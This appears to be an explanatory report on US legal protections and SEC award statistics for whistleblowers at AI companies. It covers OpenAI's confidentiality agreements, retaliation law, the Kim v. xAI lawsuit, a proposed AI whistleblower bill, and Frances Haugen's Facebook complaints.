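The second request had a precedent, because KBR had agreed to contact US employees who had signed its confidentiality statement since August 2011. The SEC would find the last request much harder to enforce, because it can check the wording of a contract but cannot easily measure whether staff feel free to speak.

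#### Senator Grassley's questions and OpenAI's reply

On August 1, Grassley (2024) sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, three questions and asked for answers within two weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted each request. Finally, he asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since then and how they had ended.

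The question about permission was well chosen because many requests would have shown that employees thought they needed OpenAI's consent. If there had been no requests, it could have been because employees didn't want to report anything or were afraid to ask.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had voided its non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees in May and had since updated its documents, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). She added that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. OpenAI does not seem to have published any written answers to the three questions.

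In a separate letter to five senators, OpenAI said it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee, NDTV reported. On August 8, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent the company further questions about its whistleblower protections and asked whether the federal government would need to intervene, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024).

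OpenAI's replies mostly concerned non-disparagement, only one of the four terms. A former employee free to criticise OpenAI in a newspaper could still believe that she needs its consent to give the SEC an internal document, or that she has signed away any award. The updated documents may have fixed this too, but an outsider would need to read them to be sure.

Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The agency has not publicly charged OpenAI over the contracts, but it investigates confidentially, so the lack of public charges does not show whether it found the contracts lawful. The biggest change came in May, when OpenAI voided the non-disparagement terms after the press coverage. The whistleblowers had not yet gone to the SEC, so their complaint did not cause that change.

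### Rule 21F-17 at private companies

OpenAI could not have used its unlisted shares as a defense. In September 2023, the SEC (2023) announced a settlement with Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska, over language in its employee separation agreements. Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings, according to Mondaq's *SEC fines private employer for language in employee separation agreements*. The SEC did not accuse the company of deceiving investors.

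Twenty-two departing employees signed Monolith's separation agreement between February 2020 and March 2023. The agreement did not forbid them to contact the SEC. According to the text quoted by the National Law Review, they kept the right to take part in an agency's action "but not the right to recover money damages" or other relief the agency awarded. The SEC concluded that this impeded reporting because it removed the incentive Congress had created. A contract can therefore violate the rule even if it states that employees are free to talk to regulators.

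Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* describes Monolith as the first privately held company that the SEC charged over such agreements. The agency had already used the rule in 2022 against David Hansen, a co-founder of NS8, a private start-up that sold fraud-detection software. An employee had warned Hansen that NS8 was inflating its customer numbers, including in material for investors. Hansen then helped cut off the employee's access to company systems and got into the employee's work computer. He paid about $97,000 to settle. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because she saw no evidence that Hansen had hindered the employee from contacting the agency.

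Peirce's objection shows why it is easier to bring a case over written terms than over a manager's conduct. An investigator can read a contract in a few minutes, but Hansen might have had several reasons for locking an employee out.

The penalties have usually been small. Monolith paid about $10,000 for each signed agreement. The SEC has no fixed penalty per agreement, but at Monolith's rate, an AI developer with 1,000 signed agreements would pay about $10 million. Unlike Monolith's penalty, that would exceed the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower award. The SEC has brought fewer of these cases lately, but the rule has not changed.

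An employee can often check an agreement for a violation without help from anyone in finance. Suppose a severance agreement says, "You will notify the legal department before disclosing company information to any third party." Without an exception for reports to the government, this probably violates Rule 21F-17, because the SEC is a third party. The agreement is probably lawful if the next paragraph says that nothing in it limits the employee's right to report to a government agency without notifying the company, or to receive an award for doing so.

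The rule protects only contact with the SEC, so it does not stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who gives test results to a journalist. Employees also cannot sue under the rule, because only the SEC can enforce it. The OpenAI whistleblowers' lawyers also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI whistleblowers file complaint with SEC on illegal NDAs*. That law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation. This immunity does not settle which documents an employee may take home.

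### Federal protection from retaliation

Even if an employee's contract is lawful, a manager might fire them for reporting a violation. Two federal statutes and a California law address such retaliation, but they differ in which employers and reports they cover.

| Law | Employers | Protected reports | How to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Listed companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules, reported internally or to federal authorities | To the Labor Department within 180 days |
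| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Listed and private companies | Possible securities violations, if the employee has told the SEC | In federal court, usually within six years |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employers in California | Suspected violations of any law, reported internally or to an agency | In state court, generally within three years |

#### Staff of listed companies and their contractors

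Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who tells a supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to investigate, about suspected securities fraud. It applies at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and has applied at Anthropic and SpaceX since they listed this year. OpenAI's confidential filing for a listing probably does not bring its staff under the Act, because the company does not yet have to file public reports.

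In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the Act also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors. The Act might therefore protect an OpenAI engineer who works on a service for Microsoft and reports a fraud on Microsoft's shareholders. Some lower courts have refused to extend this protection to reports of fraud unrelated to the listed company, so the Act would probably not protect an engineer who reported that OpenAI had misled its own investors.

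A researcher whom Anthropic fired on December 1, 2026 would have 180 days, until the end of May 2027, to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can take the case to federal court, even if her employment contract sends all disputes to private arbitration.

*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) made retaliation cases easier to win. Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to skew the research. UBS fired him soon afterwards, saying it was cutting staff. A jury found for Murray, but the federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that he had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court reversed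 that decision, ruling that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not require whistleblowers to prove such intent.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. Suppose a manager fires a researcher because her reports about a misleading investor presentation have delayed a product. Even if he bears her no ill will and sincerely thinks he is protecting the schedule, her reports contributed to his decision.

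A retaliation case can also take more than a decade. UBS fired Murray in 2012, and in 2025 the appeals court set aside the verdict again, this time because the judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely for the jury.

#### Staff of private companies

Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation covers employees of private companies as well as listed ones, so an OpenAI employee who reports a possible securities violation to the SEC has federal protection. Reporting it only within the company is not enough to qualify for protection under Dodd-Frank.

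The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they have given information to the SEC, because the law defines a whistleblower that way. A listed property company had fired Paul Somers, a vice-president, after he told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC, so he could not sue under Dodd-Frank, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. Since 2020 the SEC's rules have also required the report to be in writing, which Form TCR satisfies.

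The order of events can therefore decide a case. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells her manager on Monday that a slide for investors contains a false test score. The manager fires her on Wednesday, and she reports the slide to the SEC on Friday. Dodd-Frank does not protect her from the dismissal, because she was not yet a whistleblower when it happened. If she had reported the slide to the SEC before telling her manager, she would have a much better claim.

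Even then she might have to prove why the manager acted. In *Digital Realty* the Court said that someone who has reported to the SEC can also be protected when an employer who doesn't know about the tip punishes them for an internal report. But this applies only if another law, such as Sarbanes-Oxley, protects the internal report. That protection is straightforward at Anthropic and doubtful at OpenAI. An anonymous tip makes the motive harder to prove, since a manager who doesn't know about a tip can hardly have fired someone because of it. An employee of a private company has to weigh the safety of anonymity against the chance of winning a retaliation case later.

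Employees still have reasons to raise problems internally. A company cannot correct a false slide if nobody mentions it, and an internal report can protect a claim to an award. But an employee of a private company is safer filing with the SEC first, even if only by an hour.

Dodd-Frank offers double back pay, so an engineer who lost $450,000 in salary could recover $900,000. But courts have allowed employers to send these claims to private arbitration, and many require the employee to prove that the employer would not have acted without the report, which is harder than proving that the report was a contributing factor. Dodd-Frank also probably does not protect staff who work outside the United States. The appeals court in New York decided in 2014 that a Siemens employee in China could not use it. An engineer in London can file a tip with the SEC but would need to use British law to challenge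 a dismissal.

A third federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. It applies to any employer. Prosecutors have rarely used it, and an employee cannot bring the case herself.

#### What the employee has to believe

Under both statutes, the employee must have a "reasonable belief" that there may be a violation, but she doesn't have to be right. She must sincerely hold that belief, and it must be one that someone with her training and knowledge could reasonably hold. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit warned against making employees essentially prove a fraud before they can suggest an investigation.

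The belief does have to be about the right kind of violation. Compare two emails from a researcher at a listed AI developer:

- "I think this model is too dangerous to release."
- "This model failed the network-attack test, but the presentation for investors says it passed every test."

Only the second email clearly protects her under Sarbanes-Oxley. She doesn't have to name a statute, and she would still be protected if it turned out someone had rerun the test successfully the day before. She may be just as sincere in the first email, and it may matter more to the public, but it doesn't suggest the company misled anyone.

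Courts may judge engineers by a different standard from lawyers. They would expect a securities lawyer to know that a company is usually allowed to stay silent about an ordinary test failure, but a machine-learning engineer could reasonably be unsure.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California state court on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned listing. His suit is the best recent example of an AI safety complaint leading to a retaliation case, though it does not rely on securities law. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, gives his side.

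Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. From December 2024 he complained repeatedly that the company was spending too little on safety and warned that its chatbot Grok might help someone build a bomb or a biological weapon. He says his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him that "AI safety is useless" and that "AI will kill us all anyway". He also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that European law required, until Elon Musk intervened.

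In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Kim moved to the safety team full-time and studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently. He concluded that it did, and in August he sent a written report to xAI's legal department. Ba also received a copy. On Friday, September 12, Kim briefed Musk on the project. The following Monday, days before a planned demonstration, Ba told Kim the project was "not working out" and fired him.

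Kim brought five claims under California law, including two for retaliation and one for wrongful dismissal. The main claim relies on section 1102.5, which protects internal reports of suspected violations of any state or federal law. He argues that Grok's behaviour could breach laws on discrimination and on distributing information about weapons. He also says he believed that xAI was misleading consumers about how safe and unbiased Grok was, but he does not claim that it misled investors.

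Federal securities law would probably not have helped him. Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply because xAI and SpaceX were both private when Ba fired him. To use Dodd-Frank, he would have needed to find a similar claim in what xAI told its investors and report it to the SEC before September 15, 2025, and he does not say that he had contacted the SEC.

Kim says who received his findings and roughly when, which is the kind of detail a securities case needs. If xAI had told investors after August 2025 that its tests had found no racial bias in Grok, his report to the legal department would be good evidence that the company knew otherwise. A vaguer claim, such as that Grok is "truth-seeking", would be much harder to disprove.

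The timing of the dismissal also helps Kim. Under a California law in force since 2024, a court presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. Kim's August report falls well within that period, but xAI may be able to rebut the presumption by showing that it had another reason. Its lawyers may also question the independence of Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI who objected to the dismissal. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that made Kim its president shortly before Kim sued.

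xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The press does not appear to have reported any ruling since, and Kim's allegations remain unproven.

### Dangers that break no law

Kim could at least point to laws that Grok might have broken, but many safety concerns do not involve an obvious violation. Employees who raise such concerns have less protection. In a June 2024 open letter calling for a "right to warn", current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

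Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical company whose new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds weak safeguards, releases the model and publicly misrepresents its safety tests. Bullock and Arnold doubt that an employee who told a government agency about the test results would have any legal recourse if the company fired her.

They may be right about most agencies. But their example includes a false public statement, which may also violate securities law if it reached people buying the company's shares. An employee who reported it to the SEC would have a good argument for protection under Dodd-Frank. If the company had said nothing about its tests, she would have no such argument, even though the model would be just as dangerous. Her protection would depend on what the company had told investors, which she might not know.

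California has narrowed the gap since Bullock and Arnold wrote. Since January 2026, the state's AI safety law, SB 53, has protected some reports of danger even when the employer has broken no law. The danger must be specific and substantial and result from a catastrophic risk. The employee's job must also involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and happens to see an alarming result may not qualify. The law also came too late for Kim, whom xAI had dismissed in September 2025.

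Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, describe other gaps in protection for AI employees. A foreign employee who loses her job may also lose her visa, which makes it hard to stay and fight a case. Some states do not consistently protect warnings given as part of an employee's job, even though giving such warnings is a safety tester's job. Retaliation laws also do not usually mention equity, which makes up much of AI employees' pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. They think courts would probably let an engineer recover lost equity, but she could not be certain of that when deciding whether to report.

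#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley and a bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not anyone has broken the law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Employees could report internally or to government officials, and no contract could waive their rights.

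The bill does not appear to have become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Bullock and Arnold noted in 2025 that it had met little vocal opposition, so the delay may be due more to a lack of time than to organised opposition.

One objection to the bill is the risk to trade secrets, since a law that protected every disclosure could let a disgruntled employee pass valuable methods to a competitor. The bill largely avoids this by not protecting disclosures to journalists and campaign groups. But an employee whom officials ignored would then have no protection if she went to the press.

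Another concern is that "substantial and specific danger" has no precise meaning when applied to AI. Experts disagree widely about how likely advanced models are to cause a catastrophe, and a company might not know which of its employees' warnings the law protected. Bullock and Arnold point out that federal employees already have protection under a very similar test, so courts would have some precedent to draw on. Bullock and Arnold also think the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. It might therefore do little for some of the employees who are most worried about AI.

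Bullock and Arnold argue that the bill would impose almost no burden, because a company would only have to refrain from retaliating. Their argument is less convincing for safety teams. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities may write a warning every week, and Ganz and Koch want the law to protect such routine warnings and to presume retaliation for 90 days after each one. If Congress adopted both ideas, a company that dismissed a poor safety tester would nearly always have to rebut a presumption of retaliation. That might be justified if it protects honest testing, but it could also make companies more reluctant to hire testers or encourage them to use outside contractors instead. A shorter presumption for routine reports would reduce the problem.

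Ganz and Koch add that protection is of limited use unless an agency has the power and technical expertise to act on what employees report. The SEC can order a company to produce its test results, but only to find out whether the company misled investors or broke another securities rule. The SEC could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that the company had described accurately.

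## How many tips lead to action

In fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips and gave awards to 48 people, or one award for roughly every 560 tips. That rate is probably much lower than the chance that the SEC will act on an employee's tip, because two people sent nearly half of the tips and the awards were largely for tips from earlier years.

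### Tips, awards and denials since 2023

The figures in the table come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the SEC's (2024) letter to Senator Grassley, and Smoak's summary of the report for fiscal 2026, which the agency published on November 16.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | Tips without the two most frequent filers | People given awards | Total awarded | Claims denied |
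|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | About 11,000 | 68 | Nearly $600 million | 146 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | About 11,000 | 47 | $255 million | – |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 15,000 | 48 | $60 million | 275 |
| 2026 | – | – | 65 | $158 million | – |

The same two people sent nearly 7,000 tips in 2023, over 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. The law firm Carlton Fields noticed that the number of tips from everyone else had stopped growing by 2024. That number then rose by about a third in 2025, although awards were falling.

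The SEC's report for 2025 gives no separate figure for tips about AI. Whistleblowers choose a category when they file, and the most common in 2025 were market manipulation (28 percent), offering fraud (27 percent), corporate disclosures and financials (11 percent) and crypto assets (7 percent). A tip that a company made false claims about a model could fall under offering fraud or corporate disclosures. The disclosure category had about 3,000 tips, and the public cannot tell how many of them concern AI companies.

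Whistleblowers also compete for attention with people who complain to the SEC without joining the programme. The agency received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to Orrick (2026). Its Office of Market Intelligence screens them. In April 2024 the office had about 30 lawyers, accountants and market specialists, and it had processed more than 40,000 submissions in the previous fiscal year, or about five per person every working day. An employee would therefore be wise to put the discrepancy in the first paragraph of a tip.

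### Why awards divided by tips is not a success rate

An award comes years after the tip. The SEC (2026) says fraud cases often take two or more years to produce results. Once the case has ended and the whistleblower has applied for an award, staff gather statements from the investigators and draft a recommendation, which lawyers in two other offices review. The whistleblower can contest the preliminary decision, and the commissioners have 30 days to request a review of the final one. Many of the 48 people who received awards in 2025 had probably sent their tips before 2022, so dividing 48 by the number of tips received in 2025 compares two different groups.

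Many successful cases also cannot produce an award, because the sanctions have to exceed $1 million. The SEC has settled with Delphia, Global Predictions, Rimar, Presto and GenesisAI over their claims about AI, but the largest settlement was about $524,000, so none was large enough on its own for an award. Even when sanctions exceed $1 million, the whistleblower receives nothing if the defendant has no money left. In 2025 the SEC approved an award to someone who had identified key witnesses and documents and helped draft subpoenas, but paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

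Several people may report the same fraud, and one person may send several tips about it. The 47 people who received awards in 2024 had contributed to only 28 SEC cases, and seven of them shared one award of more than $28 million.

Some useful tips earn no award. In August 2025 the SEC denied an award to a person who had shown that a defendant in an existing case was misrepresenting his or her finances to avoid paying. The SEC based the denial on a narrow reading of its rules, even though the information had helped it recover money, according to the National Law Review's *Recent SEC Whistleblower Award Denial* (2026).

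Denials are just as hard to interpret, because anyone can apply for an award in any large case. In a 2026 order, the SEC rejected a claimant whose tip arrived about 30 months after the agency announced that the case was finished. In 2025, it barred five people from the programme over frivolous claims. It denied other claims because the information was not original, or because investigators never received or used it.

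A more useful figure would be the number of tips that led the SEC to open an investigation. Its report for 2025 doesn't give that number, and its report for 2024 covers only the 47 people who received awards that year. Of these, 27 had prompted an investigation or examination, and the other 20 had contributed significantly to one already under way.

Perhaps one in five or six large SEC cases leads to a whistleblower award. From fiscal 2021 to 2023, the SEC announced an average of 166 actions a year with sanctions above $1 million. It granted awards in 28 such cases in 2024 and 31 in 2025. The estimate compares earlier actions with later awards to allow for the delay between them. It is rough, but it suggests that the SEC builds most of its large cases without a whistleblower it considers eligible for payment.

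### Why awards fell in fiscal 2025

Lawyers who represent whistleblowers and those who represent companies give different explanations for the fall to $60 million, the lowest annual total since 2017.

Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) suggests that the SEC may be scrutinising award claims more strictly. About 15 percent of the agency's final decisions granted an award in 2025, down from 36 percent in fiscal 2021 to 2023. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports a similar drop and warns that people will be less willing to come forward if it continues.

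Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, gives a more hopeful account in Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). He thinks the office was clearing a backlog of weak claims, and he points to 82 preliminary award recommendations that were still in progress. The office's other preliminary decisions support his view. It issued 198 summary rejections, a procedure it uses for straightforward denials, and recommended awards for 82 (42 percent) of the 196 claims that went through full review.

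Neither account explains why the awards shrank, though. The SEC gave awards to almost the same number of people in 2024 and 2025, but the average award fell from about $5.4 million to about $1.3 million. The main difference was the size of the cases. One case accounted for $98 million of the 2024 total, and a single person had received $279 million in 2023. The largest award the SEC described in its 2025 report was about $12 million. The agency could also have been paying smaller percentages, but outsiders cannot check because it usually blacks out the percentage in its published orders.

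Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents employees, attributes the slowdown partly to a 17 percent cut in the SEC's staff and to new priorities under the current administration. These changes may matter more in future than they did in 2025. The SEC decided more claims in 2025 than in 2023, so the staff cut does not seem to have slowed decisions. Awards follow cases by a year or more, so a drop in new cases in 2025 could hardly have reduced that year's awards much.

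The SEC's fiscal 2026 enforcement results could reduce whistleblower awards later in the decade. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion that year, but a court treated $235 million of that as already paid in another case. If whistleblowers had prompted every case, and the SEC collected all the remaining money and paid the maximum 30 percent, awards would come to about $258 million, less than half of the total awarded in 2023. According to WilmerHale, SEC leaders regard the year as a starting point, not the new normal, so the amounts ordered may rise in later years.

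Awards have partly recovered. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, and by the end of September, $158 million to 65 people. Smoak still considers the agency stingier than it used to be, but thinks it strongly supports the programme.

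### Fewer cases over silencing agreements

The SEC brought five actions under Rule 21F-17 in fiscal 2023 and a record 11 in fiscal 2024, which it called a "blockbuster" year for protecting whistleblowers. Seven of the 2024 cases were against listed companies whose contracts, among other things, made employees give up whistleblower awards. Their penalties ranged from $19,500 to nearly $1.4 million. The SEC's report for 2025 does not mention the rule, and the law firm Debevoise says the agency has de-emphasised such cases.

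The SEC has not publicly explained the change. Its current leaders have criticised their predecessors for pursuing record-keeping violations that caused investors no direct harm, and they could make the same objection to a contract that nobody enforced. If so, an employee's report about only a bad contract is less likely to lead to a case now than in 2024. But even in that record year, the complaint about OpenAI's agreements did not lead to public charges.

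Debevoise points out that the time limit for securities fraud cases will outlast this administration. A company that makes its staff sign an unlawful agreement in December 2026 could still face a penalty in late 2031.

### A study of 30 well-known whistleblowers

The SEC's statistics don't cover why people report or what happens to them afterwards. Beri and Baker (2026) studied both questions in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, using cases from 1978 to 2020 drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the non-profit Government Accountability Project. For each case, they read interviews, news reports and academic work and filled in 58 fields, including the person's job, the wrongdoing, each step of the reporting and the likely motives. They left a field blank when the evidence was unclear, so they give many results as ranges.

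At least 90 percent of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about four-fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Half first reported the problem internally, but at least 83 percent eventually reported it to someone outside. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent had their careers damaged. At least 87 percent seemed to have a moral motive, while 27 percent had a financial motive, often along with other motives. Only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so the study cannot show how many would have responded to a reward.

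The researchers chose cases at random from lists of famous whistleblowers. A whistleblower who sends the SEC an anonymous tip, keeps her job and never speaks to a journalist will not be on such a list. The study therefore probably overstates how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation, since a dismissal makes a better news story, and understates how many stay anonymous (13 percent in the sample). Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias towards famous cases. They also included only people whose reports had succeeded, so the study cannot show what makes a report succeed. With 30 cases, even a representative sample would have a wide margin of error. A measured retaliation rate of 57 percent could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 75 percent.

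Many of the cases also have little to do with securities law. Forty-three percent involved government bodies, and intelligence was the most common field. Fraud accounted for 23 percent.

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay rewards, accept anonymous tips, employ enough staff to process them, and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. These proposals are sensible, but the 30 cases do not test them, because the study did not compare places with such an office to places without one. For rewards, Beri and Baker rely more on a 2023 review of experiments by Wallmeier, which found that money makes people more likely to report wrongdoing. The review also found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives.

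### Do employees uncover fraud, and does it change the outcome?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credited employees with 17 percent of detections, auditors with 10 percent and the SEC with 7 percent. Employees accounted for 41 percent of detections in health care, where they could often claim a share of what the government recovered, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

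The gap suggests that rewards encourage reporting, although fraud in health care may also be easier for staff to see. The study predates the SEC's programme, which has since given employees in every industry a similar incentive. It also covers only discovered frauds. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties. That is higher than Beri and Baker's figure for retaliation, but both figures exclude people who stayed anonymous.

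In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) compared several hundred American cases from 1978 to 2012, with and without an employee whistleblower, to see whether whistleblowers affect the result once the government acts. Cases with a whistleblower began sooner and ended in heavier penalties. In an early version of the study, penalties were roughly $90 million higher for companies, and prison sentences were about two years longer for executives.

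Whistleblowers may have caused some of that difference by telling investigators where to look. But employees may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have brought heavy penalties anyway. The researchers controlled for measurable differences between the cases, but they could not assign whistleblowers to cases at random. Most of the cases also predate the SEC's whistleblower awards.

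### What an employee at an AI company can learn from the figures

None of these studies covers AI companies separately, so an employee cannot use them to calculate her own chances, but they do suggest which circumstances help. In fiscal 2024, 62 percent of the 47 people who received awards were insiders, and 43 relied at least partly on first-hand knowledge. This does not prove that insiders succeed more often, because the SEC does not report what share of all tips comes from them. But an engineer with a dated test result and the slide that contradicts it has first-hand evidence that most outsiders lack.

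The size of an award depends more on the size of the company than on the quality of the evidence. Someone who exposes a start-up that raised $3 million may well get nothing, while the same evidence about a leading developer could lead to a large award. In 2024, when the largest possible award was $5 million or less, the SEC applied its presumption in favour of the full 30 percent about nine times out of ten. The agency reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in 2025, up from three in 2024.

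The average award in fiscal 2026 was about $2.4 million, a little over four times the median annual pay that Ganz and Koch cite for an Anthropic engineer. A few large payments raise that average, and a lawyer may take a share. The money would arrive years after any dismissal, so an employee could not rely on it to replace her salary.

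## How a discrepancy is proved

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto include "proof of discrepancy between public statements and internal reality" in their list of what AI staff can report. Such proof has five parts:

1. The exact statement, with its date, speaker and audience.
2. The internal fact that contradicted it on that date.
3. Evidence that the speaker knew this fact or recklessly ignored it (scienter).
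4. A reason why an investor would care about it (materiality).
5. A purchase or sale of securities that the statement could have influenced.

The five parts have to concern the same model and the same period. A test from July does not show that a statement in March was false, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another. Few employees have all five parts, but the SEC can demand the missing ones from the company.

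The law also limits what an employee may copy. General information about those limits can't replace advice on her particular case, so she should consult a lawyer before collecting anything.

### Frances Haugen's complaints about Facebook

Frances Haugen, the data scientist who gave Facebook's internal documents to the SEC in 2021, secretly copied tens of thousands of them before she left the company that May. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints based on them, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. Each complaint covered one subject and compared what Facebook had told the public with what its staff had written. The complaint about teenagers was only five pages long. The table sorts its contents, as described by CBS News and the online law journal Just Security, into the five parts.

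| Part | Complaint about teenagers |
|---|---|
| Statement | In March 2021 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told Congress he did not believe the company's platform harmed children |
| Internal fact | In company research, 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, and 17% said it made eating problems worse |
| Knowledge | Haugen's lawyers alleged that Zuckerberg knew about the findings |
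| Importance to investors | Families might leave, regulators might act, and some people would not invest for ethical reasons |
| Sale of securities | Facebook's shares traded on Nasdaq |

The statement was a weak point because Zuckerberg was giving an opinion. Facebook also responded to the research by saying that on 11 of 12 well-being issues, teenage girls who struggled with the issue said Instagram made it better rather than worse. An employee should therefore point the SEC to the whole study, including the results that favour the company, since the company will certainly mention them.

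Another complaint shows why exact wording matters. Facebook said it found more than 90 percent of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Haugen's lawyers contrasted this with an internal estimate that Facebook removed as little as 3 to 5 percent of hate speech. Just Security warns that the figures are hard to compare because executives and researchers framed them differently.

Both figures could be accurate. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, including 38 that its software found before anyone complained. The software found 95 percent of the messages Facebook removed, even though Facebook removed only 4 percent of the total. An employee who called the 95 percent figure false would be wrong. She could argue that it was a half-truth if listeners would think Facebook was removing nearly all hate speech, but she would need the speaker's exact words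 to make that argument.

### What followed from the complaints

The SEC has not publicly brought a case over Haugen's complaints. The usual five-year limit on civil penalties has passed for the statements they covered, unless the company agreed to extend it.

Some lawyers doubted from the start that the complaints described securities fraud. A commentator for Thomson Reuters who read redacted copies was sceptical that they did, whatever harm Facebook had done to society. The law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck pointed out that the complaints largely concerned risks to Facebook's reputation, which are harder to prove material than false financial results. In February 2022 Haugen's lawyers filed two more complaints, about misinformation on climate change and covid-19. Legal experts called that approach "creative", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Whistleblower Alleges Facebook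 Misled Investors About Climate*.

#### The investors' lawsuit

The investors who sued Meta, formerly Facebook, challenged 60 statements from April to October 2021. The US District Court for the Northern District of California let them proceed on 14 in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

| Subject | Statements challenged | Allowed to proceed | Main problems with the rest |
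|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for prominent users | 16 | 2 | Quotations from unidentified documents |
| Algorithm and removal of harmful content | 23 | 0 | Old or unidentified reports, and some that did not contradict the statement |
| Instagram's effect on young people | 17 | 12 | Opinions, and research on a different age group or product |
| Duplicate accounts | 4 | 0 | A small sample of new accounts only |

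The investors quoted internal documents, including one that said Meta reviewed less than 10 percent of the content flagged by its special programme for prominent users. But they had taken the quotations from *The Wall Street Journal* and could not tell the judge who wrote the documents, who received them or what else they contained. She dismissed most of the claims about the programme for that reason. The two that survived concerned statements that the programme applied only in limited cases. For those, the investors also had an October 2021 report in which Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its content decisions, called a similar statement misleading.

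Haugen had given the government the documents themselves, so this problem does not mean that her own evidence was poor. But a quotation is much weaker evidence when nobody can say where it came from, so an employee should record each document's title, author, date and recipients.

Some of the investors' evidence also didn't match the dates or subjects of the statements they challenged. They used reports from 2017 to 2019 to challenge what Meta said about its algorithm in 2021, but the algorithm could have changed by then. They cited studies of teenagers to challenge a statement by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, that there was little research on social media and children under 13. They also cited an internal presentation, which had found that existing users opened at least 32 percent of about 5,000 new accounts, but nothing showed that this was true of new accounts in general, let alone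 of all accounts.

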